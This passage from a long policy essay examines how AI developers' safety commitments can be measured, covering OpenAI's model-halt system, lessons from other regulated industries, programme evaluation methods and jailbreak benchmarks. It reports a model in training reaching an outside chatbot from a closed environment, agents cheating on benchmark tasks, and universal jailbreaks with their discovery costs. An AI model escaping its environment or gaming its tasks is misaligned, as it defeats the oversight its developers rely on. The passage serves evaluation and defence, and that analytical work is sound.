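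So the figure is a hard limit on one well-defined interval, and a single logged time of 40 seconds would disprove it. Few safety claims by AI developers are as easy to falsify, but the interval covers only a small part of an emergency.

The 35 seconds don't include the time before the stop order, when a monitor has to detect the problem and a person or program has to decide that it is serious. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's targets for those earlier steps, as of August. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under those targets, the whole response could take an hour, and the 35 seconds would be about 1%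 of it.

In September, OpenAI missed the middle target. A model in training had found a way to reach an outside chatbot from an environment that should have been closed. Diario TI reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, people were unsure whether to stop it, and somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A guaranteed halt within 35 seconds of the order would have saved little of that time unless the order had also come sooner.

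OpenAI is not quite consistent about when timing starts. In a post reproduced in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026), the company counts from "a decision to intervene". If a monitor sends the order automatically, the decision and the order happen at nearly the same time. If a committee decides and an engineer then has to find the right job, the order may come several minutes after the decision.

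CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program that an agent has already launched could presumably keep running too. The 35-second limit applies only to research systems, not to customer products. OpenAI says it has other ways to withdraw those products but doesn't say how long they take. The company has published no independent test results and no figures for how often it has used the halt or how many halts were false alarms.

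OpenAI repeated the 35-second figure on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Both times, the figure describes what the system does now. It would become a commitment if OpenAI also said how long the limit will hold, who will check it and what the company will do if a halt takes longer.

### What other industries learned

Governments have chosen between rules about effects and rules about deliverables for decades. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes rules that prescribe means, rules that require management processes and rules that set performance standards. To reduce pollution, for example, a regulator can order factories to install a particular filter, order them to analyse their own hazards and follow a plan, or limit their emissions. "We will deploy a classifier" commits a developer to means,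 a safety framework is mostly a management process, and xAI's 1-in-20 ceiling was a performance standard.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer explain when each type of regulation makes sense. Prescribing the means works when firms are alike and the regulator knows what is effective. Performance standards work when the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost. When firms differ and results are hard to measure, requiring good management may be the best option. Catastrophic misuse of AI fits that last description, which helps to explain why the EU and California regulate safety frameworks. Resistance to jailbreaks and the time needed to halt a model are much easier to measure, so the case for performance standards is stronger for them.

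Britain moved away from prescribing means after the Piper Alpha disaster. On July 6, 1988, the night crew of that North Sea oil platform started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that detailed regulations had encouraged operators to follow the rules and neglect hazards the rules did not mention. He recommended regulations that set goals and let operators choose the means. Under the regime that followed, operators could not run an installation until the regulator accepted its safety case.

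The goals could be quite precise. Each platform needed a refuge where the crew could survive a fire long enough to escape, and the regulator looked for evidence that accidents would overwhelm it no more than about once in 1,000 years. That rate was too low to observe directly, so engineers estimated it from the frequency of leaks, the spread of fires and the strength of walls. Much of the regime was about management, since operators did the analysis and inspectors judged it. Britain has had no comparable platform disaster since. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because such disasters are rare and equipment improved over the same period.

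New Zealand tried goal-setting with far less checking. In the early 1990s it replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code. Exterior walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, but builders could choose how. Many built houses with seamless plaster-like cladding, small eaves and frames of untreated pine, which rots when wet. Councils and private certifiers approved the designs largely on judgement, and the private certifiers had a reason to be lenient because they competed for business. The leaks often appeared years later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the damage at about 42,000 homes and NZ$11.3 billion. Peter May, a political scientist who studied the affair, blamed weak accountability. The goal was reasonable, but nobody reliably checked in advance whether a wall would meet it, and nobody was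 certain to pay for the damage if it didn't.

Regulators set an exact limit on nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars and tested the cars in a laboratory, assuming they would behave the same way on the road. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit. Engineers from West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The EU has since added tests on real roads.

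### Objections

Developers don't control attackers or rivals, which is a strong reason not to promise a final effect such as fewer attacks. It is a weaker reason not to make a promise about what a defined red team can do, because the developer controls most of what determines that result. New attack techniques remain a problem, but companies in other fields often make promises under uncertainty. For example, a roofer can't control the weather but may still give a 15-year guarantee, which settles who will pay for repairs and gives the roofer a reason to do good work.

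Some harms are too rare to measure directly. If a safeguard reduced the expected rate of disasters from one in 100 years to one in 1,000, the probability of a decade without a disaster would rise only from about 90% to 99%, so ten quiet years would be little evidence that the safeguard worked. The offshore industry dealt with this by measuring events that can lead to disasters, and Cullen recommended that the regulator keep a database of leaks. AI developers can likewise measure successful jailbreaks, slow halts and accounts that stayed open after a warning, but they lack the long record that lets an oil engineer calculate how often a leak becomes a fire. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries learned gradually from accidents, which may be unacceptable where a single accident could be irreversible. Developers therefore have a better basis today for a commitment about jailbreaks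 than for one to reduce the probability of catastrophe by a stated amount, which would be mostly guesswork.

Organisations also game targets. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests is a crude example, but honest organisations can drift into gaming too. English ambulance services once had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, describes how services started the clock at different moments, and how some recorded suspiciously many arrivals just inside the limit. Similarly, an AI developer could train a model on the test questions, move awkward queries out of the "restricted" category, or delay logging a stop order until it was ready to act on it.

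Some of this gaming is preventable. An independent tester can keep the requests secret and replace them regularly, a second ceiling, on refusals, penalizes blocking everything, and checks on the live product can catch a system that behaves well only in tests. These measures are incomplete, but deliverables are at least as easy to game, because a company can install a filter and set it to block almost nothing.

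The objection about timing is the hardest to answer. When a risk is new, a developer may not know what to measure, and an invented number can do more harm than a blank. xAI's "X%" was at least candid. The company can instead promise dated deliverables. For example, it could commit to publishing a test by June, the current result by September, and a threshold with reasons by December. If it misses a date, everyone can see it. Without dates, it could keep promising to develop a measure indefinitely and never produce one.

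### When to promise a deliverable

A deliverable is a better commitment than an effect when people already have good reason to believe the deliverable works and can easily check that it is in place. For example, there is already good reason to believe that encrypting model weights helps protect them from theft, and an auditor can confirm the encryption in an afternoon. Deliverables are also better for anything outsiders need in order to judge effects, such as logs, test results and access for researchers, because outsiders can't check a promise to be effective if the company keeps all the evidence.

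In most other cases, a company should promise both to install a safeguard and to make it effective, and treat these as separate obligations. If installing an approved filter counts as proof of effectiveness, the company has no reason to act when people get past it. If the company promises only effectiveness, outsiders may not learn that nobody installed the filter until there is a failure.

For OpenAI's halt system, a commitment written as deliverables would be to register every research job with Control Room, run unannounced drills each quarter, and publish the time taken at each stage. A commitment written as an effect would limit the time from a model's first forbidden action to its last output. If OpenAI met its August targets, that limit would be about an hour plus the time a concern takes to surface, for which the company has given no figure.

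## What does evaluation science contribute?

Programme evaluation is the study of whether social, health and development programmes, such as job training, vaccination campaigns and police patrols, achieve their aims. The results chain comes from this field, which also has methods for testing each step of the chain and for estimating what would have happened without the programme.

### Theory of change

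A theory of change is a results chain plus the assumptions that must hold for each step to lead to the next. The American evaluator Carol Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), illustrated it with a job training programme that teaches disadvantaged young people skills so that they can find work. Weiss broke the plan into more than a dozen "micro-steps". Young people have to hear about the course, sign up, attend regularly and learn something. Then there must be jobs nearby, employers must hire the trainees, and the trainees must stay in their jobs.

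Any of these steps can fail, which helps explain why such programmes achieve so little. Weiss wrote that, in the best cases, training raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. Policymakers hailed a San Diego programme as a great success because about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had jobs after two years. Some of that difference later faded.

An evaluator who collects data on each assumption can find the step that failed. But people may state their theories so loosely that no finding could contradict them, so Weiss suggested that they also spell out what they are not assuming. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six published theory-based evaluations and found that the evaluators did not always explain how their data related to the theory.

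### A worked example: identity checks for biology

Suppose a company trains its public model to refuse detailed questions about advanced biology, and offers a less restricted version to scientists who prove who they are and where they work. The company ultimately wants fewer people to succeed in causing biological harm. The table sets out a theory of change for this identity and workplace check and, for each link, a finding that would refute it.

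| Link | Assumption | Indicator | Refuting finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The check covers all advanced biology functions | Staff have included every product and interface | Share of advanced answers that go to verified accounts | Unverified users get advanced answers through an overlooked interface |
| 2. The check exposes false identities | Reviewers can spot forged papers and invented employers | Share of test applications with false papers that reviewers reject | Testers with false papers routinely get accounts |
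| 3. The check keeps out dangerous people | People who intend harm lack genuine credentials or won't risk giving their names | Share of past attackers who would have failed the check | Most past attackers with relevant skills had genuine credentials |
| 4. Only verified people use verified accounts | Scientists don't lend, sell or lose control of their accounts | Share of verified accounts with signs of a second user | Testers can easily buy a working account |
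| 5. The public model doesn't give the same help | Its filters and refusal training withstand attack | Success rate of red-teamers without verified accounts | These red-teamers get most of the restricted help |
| 6. People without access find no good substitute | Rival models, open-weight models and textbooks are much less useful | Scores of the best alternatives on the same tasks | An open-weight model does about as well |
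| 7. Without the help, fewer people cause harm | Some of them had everything else they needed | Difference in success between people with and without the model in a controlled trial | Both groups do equally well |
| 8. Legitimate scientists can carry on working | The check is quick and fair | Waiting times and rejection rates, by country and type of employer | Many genuine scientists give up or move to a service without checks |

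Losses at several links can add up to a large one. Imagine that 100 people who intend harm apply for access, and reviewers turn away 90. If a fifth of those 90 buy or borrow a verified account, 72 remain without help. If a quarter of the 72 jailbreak the public model, 54 remain, and if half of the 54 find an equally good open-weight model, 27 remain. The company could truthfully say its check stops 90% of dangerous applicants, although it keeps help from only 27%. Link 7 then determines how many of those 27 would otherwise have hurt anyone.

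Developers can test links 1 and 2 on their own, and red teams often test link 5. Links 3, 4 and 6 are easier to neglect because they depend on what people do outside the company's systems. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 give reason to worry about link 3. The FBI concluded that they came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would presumably have passed any check of identity and employer. To test link 6, an evaluator has to try rivals' models and find out where rejected applicants go. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, notes that assessments of offender behaviour and movement between platforms are still uncommon, and that companies may lack an incentive to give researchers the access they need.

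Evaluators may skip measuring a causal link if earlier research has established it. In Weiss's example, evaluators of programmes that help people stop smoking only count how many people quit, because medical researchers proved long ago that quitting improves health. No comparable body of research shows that people do less harm when an AI model refuses to help them with biology. A developer that reports only how many requests it blocked is therefore relying on an unproven link.

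### Did the safeguard run as designed?

Process evaluation studies how a programme ran rather than what it achieved. Much of it concerns implementation fidelity, and *A Conceptual Framework for Implementation Fidelity* (Christopher Carroll and colleagues, 2007) divides this into content, coverage, frequency and duration. For the identity check, an evaluator would ask whether reviewers phoned employers, what share of accounts they checked, how often they rechecked them, and whether they kept this up once a backlog formed.

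Without this information, an evaluator may blame a good idea for poor delivery, or credit an idea for results it did not produce. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, a blog post on a later article by Weiss, describes a programme that staff carry out correctly and that gets good results, but not for the reasons its designers expected. The company's check, for example, might reduce misuse only because applicants have to wait three weeks and impatient people of every kind give up. If the company then hired more reviewers to clear the queue, misuse could rise again, and managers who had credited the document checks would not understand why.

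High fidelity to a written procedure is not always desirable when people are trying to beat it. A reviewer who notices a new type of forgery should depart from the instructions and tell colleagues why. A process evaluator therefore needs to distinguish sensible adaptation from cutting corners, which usually means talking to staff as well as reading the logs.

### What works for whom

An average effect can hide large differences between settings. Realist evaluation, which Pawson and Tilley (2004) set out for British policymakers in *Realist Evaluation*, starts from this problem. Realist evaluators ask what works, for whom and in what circumstances. They answer by describing a mechanism (how the measure changes what people do), a context in which it operates, and the pattern of outcomes that should follow.

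Tilley's *Understanding Public Car Parks, Crime and CCTV* applied the approach to security cameras in English car parks. According to a summary by the US Office of Justice Programs, cameras might help the police catch thieves, deter others, or reassure drivers, who then use the car park more and watch over it themselves. A later review for the Home Office's Policing and Reducing Crime Unit found that cameras reduced crime slightly overall and worked best against vehicle crime in car parks. They had little or no effect in city centres and on public transport, so the average would have overstated the benefit to a council installing them in its city centre.

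An identity check could also work through several mechanisms. It may exclude people without credentials, deter people who don't want to give their names, or help the police trace someone afterwards. Exclusion might work against a lone novice but not against a government that can issue real passports to its agents. Each mechanism should leave different traces. If the check works mainly by deterrence, many people will abandon their applications at the page that asks for a passport, whereas if it works mainly by exclusion, reviewers will reject many completed applications.

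Deterrence also depends on what people believe. In a South Wales experiment, residents marked their property so that the police could identify it if it was stolen. Tilley reports that the effect appeared to come from publicizing the scheme to local burglars, not from the marking itself. A developer that doesn't publicize its identity checks might lose part of their effect, though it should still keep secret how it detects forgeries.

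Crime prevention is the branch of programme evaluation most relevant to misuse, because it deals with people who want the programme to fail. Misusers try to get round a safeguard or go elsewhere, whereas most trainees on a job course want a job. Standard methods can badly overstate a safeguard's effect if evaluators ignore how misusers respond to it.

Criminologists use the term "displacement" for the movement of crime to new places, times or methods. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as cameras and street lighting. It found displacement in 26% of observations and the reverse in 27%, where crime also fell in places or categories that the measure didn't target. Offenders therefore adapt less than a pessimist might expect, but this may not carry over to AI. A car thief must travel to another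 car park and learn its layout, while a chatbot user only has to open another tab, and one person who finds a jailbreak can post it for thousands of others. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) points out that terrorists and people who sexually exploit children already move between online services, so each company sees only a fragment of the problem. It adds that one AI company's restrictions may not help if another company fills the gap.

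Evaluators can account for adaptation, at least to techniques already in use, by repeating their measurements, dating every result and checking whether harm has moved elsewhere.

### Estimating what would have happened

According to TASO's *Realist evaluation*, Pawson and Tilley are sceptical of experiments because they think comparing a treated group with a control group strips out the context that explains the result. This is a fair criticism of a trial that produces only one average, but an evaluator can run a trial in several settings and compare the effects. Experiments also provide direct evidence of what would have happened without the treatment, which a plausible story about mechanisms does not.

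In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets the programme. If the groups are large, they should be alike in other respects, so any substantial difference in results is probably due to the programme. A developer can run such a trial when neither group faces serious danger. For example, it could give half of all applicants a short identity form and half a long one, then compare how many genuine scientists finish each. It could also test whether a warning or a week's suspension is better at stopping people who use its model for spam. But it can't ethically remove protections against biological weapons for a random half of its users, because the possible victims never agreed to take part.

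Volunteers in a controlled setting can play the role of attackers, as they do in uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for trials that measure how AI systems affect human performance.

Trials of real misuse also need very large numbers of people, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose one user in 100,000 seeks help with a biological weapon each year, and a safeguard would halve that rate. A developer would need about 4.7 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The largest companies have that many users, but they would count only the attempts their monitors noticed, which may be a poor guide to attacks.

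A staggered roll-out avoids permanently denying anyone the programme. The evaluator introduces it in one area after another, in random order, and areas that are still waiting serve as controls. The Gambia introduced hepatitis B vaccination in stages over four years from 1986 because it could not reach all its infants at once. A developer without enough reviewers to check every customer in the same month could proceed country by country. It would have to keep the schedule secret until the roll-out is complete, because misusers could use it to find unchecked accounts. It could then publish the schedule and results for outsiders to examine. Delaying the safeguard in some countries for an experiment would be hard to justify if the developer could immediately protect everyone against a catastrophic harm.

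The third design is a before-and-after comparison with controls. The evaluator measures the change where the programme exists and subtracts the change in similar places without it. This removes the effect of trends common to both, such as a news story that makes people everywhere curious about anthrax. A developer can often do this with records it already has. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

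Displacement violates this assumption. Suppose two groups of countries have the same number of users, and only one group has an identity check. Suspicious biology requests fall from 40 to 30 per million users in the countries with the check and rise from 40 to 50 in those without it. The calculation gives (30 − 40) − (50 − 40) = −20, an apparent reduction of 20 per million. But if misusers switched to accounts in unchecked countries, the total hasn't changed and the true effect is zero. Randomised trials and staggered roll-outs have the same problem whenever people can move between groups.

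Adding up requests across both groups would reveal movement between countries, but to detect movement to other companies, researchers need to measure harm outside the developer's own systems. For child sexual abuse material, *Position* suggests that investigators could trace AI-generated images in circulation back to the models that produced them, as a rough measure of how well those models' safeguards work.

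### When no experiment is possible

None of these designs can measure whether a safeguard prevents biological attacks, because such attacks are too rare. The evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for programmes that can't be tested by experiment. According to his *Contribution Analysis* (ILAC, 2008), an evaluator can reasonably conclude that a programme contributed to a result if its theory of change is plausible, staff carried out the planned activities, the expected chain of results occurred, and the evaluator has assessed the other influences on the outcome. The evaluator first assembles the existing evidence into a "contribution story", then looks for its weakest links, collects new evidence on those and revises the story.

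If companies selling synthetic DNA received fewer suspicious orders in the year after an AI developer introduced identity checks, an evaluator would confirm that the checks ran and try to find out what rejected applicants did next. The evaluator would also consider whether the DNA companies had tightened their own screening, whether a well-publicised prosecution had scared people off, and whether buyers had learned to make their orders look innocent. If the evidence went against these explanations, the evaluator could reasonably conclude that the checks helped.

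BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* states that the method is unsuitable for working out how much of an outcome a programme caused. It would therefore not be reasonable to use it to claim that safeguards cut suspicious orders by 30%, and it can't show that a company has kept a commitment with a numerical threshold for harm. The result also depends on whether the evaluator thinks of the right alternative explanations. A company that analyses its own safeguards has little reason to search hard for other explanations, so it should ask a critic to supply some.

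Mayne distinguishes three levels of analysis. At the least demanding level, the evaluator only develops the theory of change and confirms that the programme was delivered. That can be enough for a vaccination programme, since earlier programmes have shown that the vaccine produces immunity. At the next level, the evaluator also looks for changes in the people the programme reaches directly. At the most demanding level, the evaluator also looks for evidence of the final effects. For identity checks, a developer could reach the second level with its own records, test applications and interviews with applicants, but it would need help from rival developers, DNA companies and the police to reach the third.

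### An evaluation science for AI

AI researchers have also begun to borrow from industries that test drugs, aircraft and cars. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should measure how AI systems perform in real use, keep refining their measures and build lasting institutions.

One argument for studying how AI is used in practice comes from medicine, where doctors and patients report side effects that trials missed. For example, reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination led to a warning and new dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17. By contrast, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

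Measures improve when evaluators compare test results with later experience. Car safety campaigns first focused on bad drivers, then on how well cars protect their occupants, and later also on how well they protect pedestrians and cyclists. Likewise, if developers learn that people often misunderstand and misapply working code written by AI, they can start testing whether code is readable as well as whether it runs. Such work takes money and computing time. In 2022, a single run of HELM, a set of tests for language models, cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

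These proposals suit malfunctions better than misuse, because a patient with chest pain has good reason to report it, while someone who gets weapons advice from a chatbot won't. Refining the tests matters even more for misuse, though, because attackers change their methods.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) uses a results chain to plan an evaluation before anyone chooses a test. In its example, a rail operator wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. The operator's staff first say what worries them, such as extra work or unfair rankings. Evaluators then work out which questions they can answer from the tool's output alone and which require watching recruiters use it. The same exercise would help a safeguard team notice that a red team can't test link 6.

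Health researchers also have a shared system for rating the strength of a body of evidence, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers rate their certainty about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs of unpublished studies, or indirect evidence, meaning evidence about people or outcomes other than the ones that matter. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

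AI policy has no established equivalent. The International AI Safety Report judges sources by their originality, impact, and openness about methods and limitations. These criteria help to exclude poor work but don't give policymakers a common scale.

GRADE rates each outcome separately, which would be especially useful for safeguards. If 93 novices attack a filter and only one gets through, that is good evidence that similar novices rarely succeed. It is much weaker evidence that the filter prevents attacks, because the test uses paid testers rather than real attackers and measures useful answers rather than harm. A reviewer would probably rate the certainty of that second conclusion low or very low.

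Regulators can still act when the evidence has a low rating. GRADE separates certainty about the evidence from the strength of a recommendation, so a medical panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if patients would otherwise die. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and AI companies could do the same if regulators insisted on high certainty before requiring any safeguard. For a safeguard against biological weapons, a sensible response to a low rating is to keep the safeguard and pay for better evidence.

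## How is resistance to misuse measured?

Testers use five main measures of a safeguard's resistance to attack: the share of attacks that succeed, the number of universal jailbreaks found, the money needed to find one, the expert time needed to find one, and the severity of each. The results can differ widely, even for the same model in the same month.

### Attack success rate

An attack success rate depends on what testers divide by. Some divide the number of successful attempts by the total number of attempts. Others divide the number of harmful requests or scenarios for which at least one of several attempts worked by the total number of requests or scenarios. The second method often gives a much higher figure.

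Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks on December 1, 2026. One covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

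If attempts are independent, a reader can convert such figures to a rate per attempt with the same calculation as for the earlier ten-attempt figure. A success rate of 94.3% within 15 attacks corresponds to about 17% per attack, and 2.3% corresponds to less than 0.2%. Similarly, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

If each attempt to get past a filter had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter always misses one particular request in a hundred and always blocks the other 99, the average success rate per attempt is also 1%, but repeating a blocked request 100 times never works. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than 63%. Testers can show which case applies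 by publishing the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and controls what it publishes. It also runs private evaluations for AI developers, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's own model came last on prompt injection, which is some evidence that these ties did not make the tests lenient.

The tracker also covers cheating, where an agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing its task. Cheating is a malfunction rather than misuse, and a different company leads that ranking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. A buyer who wants a safe agent would have to look at both rankings.

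### Counting universal jailbreaks

Testers also count the universal jailbreaks they can find. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, did this in July 2026 for four leading models: xAI's Grok 4.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

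The team built its attacks from 67 techniques, most of which it adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team took a sample. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on each model.

Testing every attack on every request would have taken more than two million queries, so the team screened the attacks first. An attack passed if it worked on at least half of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. The team tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it worked on at least 54 (75%). The first screen should have rejected few attacks that would meet this threshold, since an attack that works on 75% of requests has about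 a 97% chance of passing that screen.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The number of universal attacks therefore depends heavily on how the attacks were chosen, and it is most informative when every model faces the same ones.

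The models differed much less without jailbreaks. The team also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if any try got a harmful answer. Grok 4.5 answered 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Grok 4.5 answered only one of the 144 chemical and biological requests. It would easily have met xAI's old ceiling of 1 in 20 on these questions, although the team found universal jailbreaks for it in chemistry.

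No attack was universal in biology, even against the two weaker models, apparently because Google and xAI had built strong filters for biology and relied mostly on the models' own refusals elsewhere. Google's systems blocked at least 97% of the plain biological requests before the model generated anything, but no more than 3% of the plain requests in any other domain. xAI's systems blocked more than 80% of the biological requests, 39% of the chemical ones and under 10% of the rest. The biology result is hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes a $58 attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain.

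Automated graders counted an attack as successful if the answer complied with the request, stayed relevant and contained at least half of the harmful details on a list. People labelled 600 of the answers by hand and found that the graders had recorded a success for 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those error rates were the same for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for the graders to record a 75% success rate.

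The counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore probably too low, and a successful attack on the other two might have gone uncounted. However, when people checked 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, they found no successful attacks that the graders had missed. The team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the random and expert results together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of these are probably similar, since they draw on the same 67 techniques, and a developer might disable dozens with one patch. The totals show that a model has serious weaknesses, but not how many fixes it needs.

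FAR.AI also turned the test into a benchmark for developers, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if its safeguards prevent every known or easily discovered combination of these techniques from reliably getting it to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. But if a model fails, its developer has left out defences that competitors already use and have described in public. A regulator or government buyer can therefore use the standard to reject the weakest products without deciding how much security is enough.

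### The price of a jailbreak

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is an average, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on the random search by the 63 jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. Their hypothetical attacker tries attacks in random order on eight requests each, tests the promising ones on about a hundred requests, and stops at the first that proves universal. The estimate depends on the price of a query, the share of attacks that work, and how similar the successful attacks are to one another.

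The estimated cost of finding a first universal jailbreak is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, in the four domains where any were found, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simple average can be very different. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, FAR.AI's announcement gives an average of $24, compared with an estimated $206 for the first jailbreak. Both methods put the models in the same order, so the figures are more useful for ranking models than as actual prices.

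The figures also leave out much of what a real attack would require, since they cover queries but not the work of building FAR.AI's tools or the red-teamer's time. Nor do they account for the chance that the company closes the attacker's account, which might well happen to someone who sends thousands of requests about explosives. A developer with good monitoring but weak filters would therefore look worse on this measure than it is.

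### What finding nothing shows

FAR.AI could not calculate an average cost per success for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no successes, so it gave a lower bound instead.

The reasoning is the same as for the 59 novices who all had to fail. If a share *p* of all possible attacks were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing them 1,000 times in a row would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After *n* tries without a success, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

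The upper limit on the rate gives a lower limit on an attacker's average cost. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would need to try about 333 attacks on average to find one that works. At $40 per test, this would cost about $13,000, and more if working attacks were rarer. Timm and colleagues arrived at $14,200 with a more detailed calculation of the same kind.

That is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay far less. At a success rate of 0.3% per try, about one attacker in seven would find a jailbreak within the first 50 tries, which would cost at most $2,000 in the example above.

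The bound also depends on how many attacks the testers tried. FAR.AI gives the same bound, $14,200, for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Grok 4.5 in biology, but the three may not be equally secure. If the team had tried 10,000 random attacks and still found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times higher with the same safeguards. The "hundredfold gap" in the title of the press release therefore depends partly on the size of the test. It also comes from comparing the simple average for Grok 4.5 with a bound from the more detailed method. With the detailed method for both, the gap is at least 70-fold to 140-fold, depending on the domain.

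Above all, the calculation covers only attacks drawn at random from FAR.AI's pool. The team left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the target's answers. These require more resources but can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards, and the bound does not apply to an attacker who uses them.

### Expert time

Some testers count the hours a skilled person needs to break a safeguard. This measures human effort, which FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out. The best-known result comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The institute's red-teamers looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes in the first model, where a publicly known weakness was enough. It took more than seven hours in the second, roughly 40 times as long, and the red-teamers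 had to develop a new attack.

The increase is encouraging, but seven hours is still less than one working day. The comparison also covers only two models in one of the best-defended domains, so it may not represent the industry as a whole. The AI Security Institute found some other recent models vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and it usually found safeguards easier to bypass outside biology. By December 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

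The institute found only a weak relationship between how capable a model was and how hard it was to break. Models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance in a public attack competition. The effort a company put into its defences seemed to matter much more. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation, since the four models it tested were all their companies' flagships.

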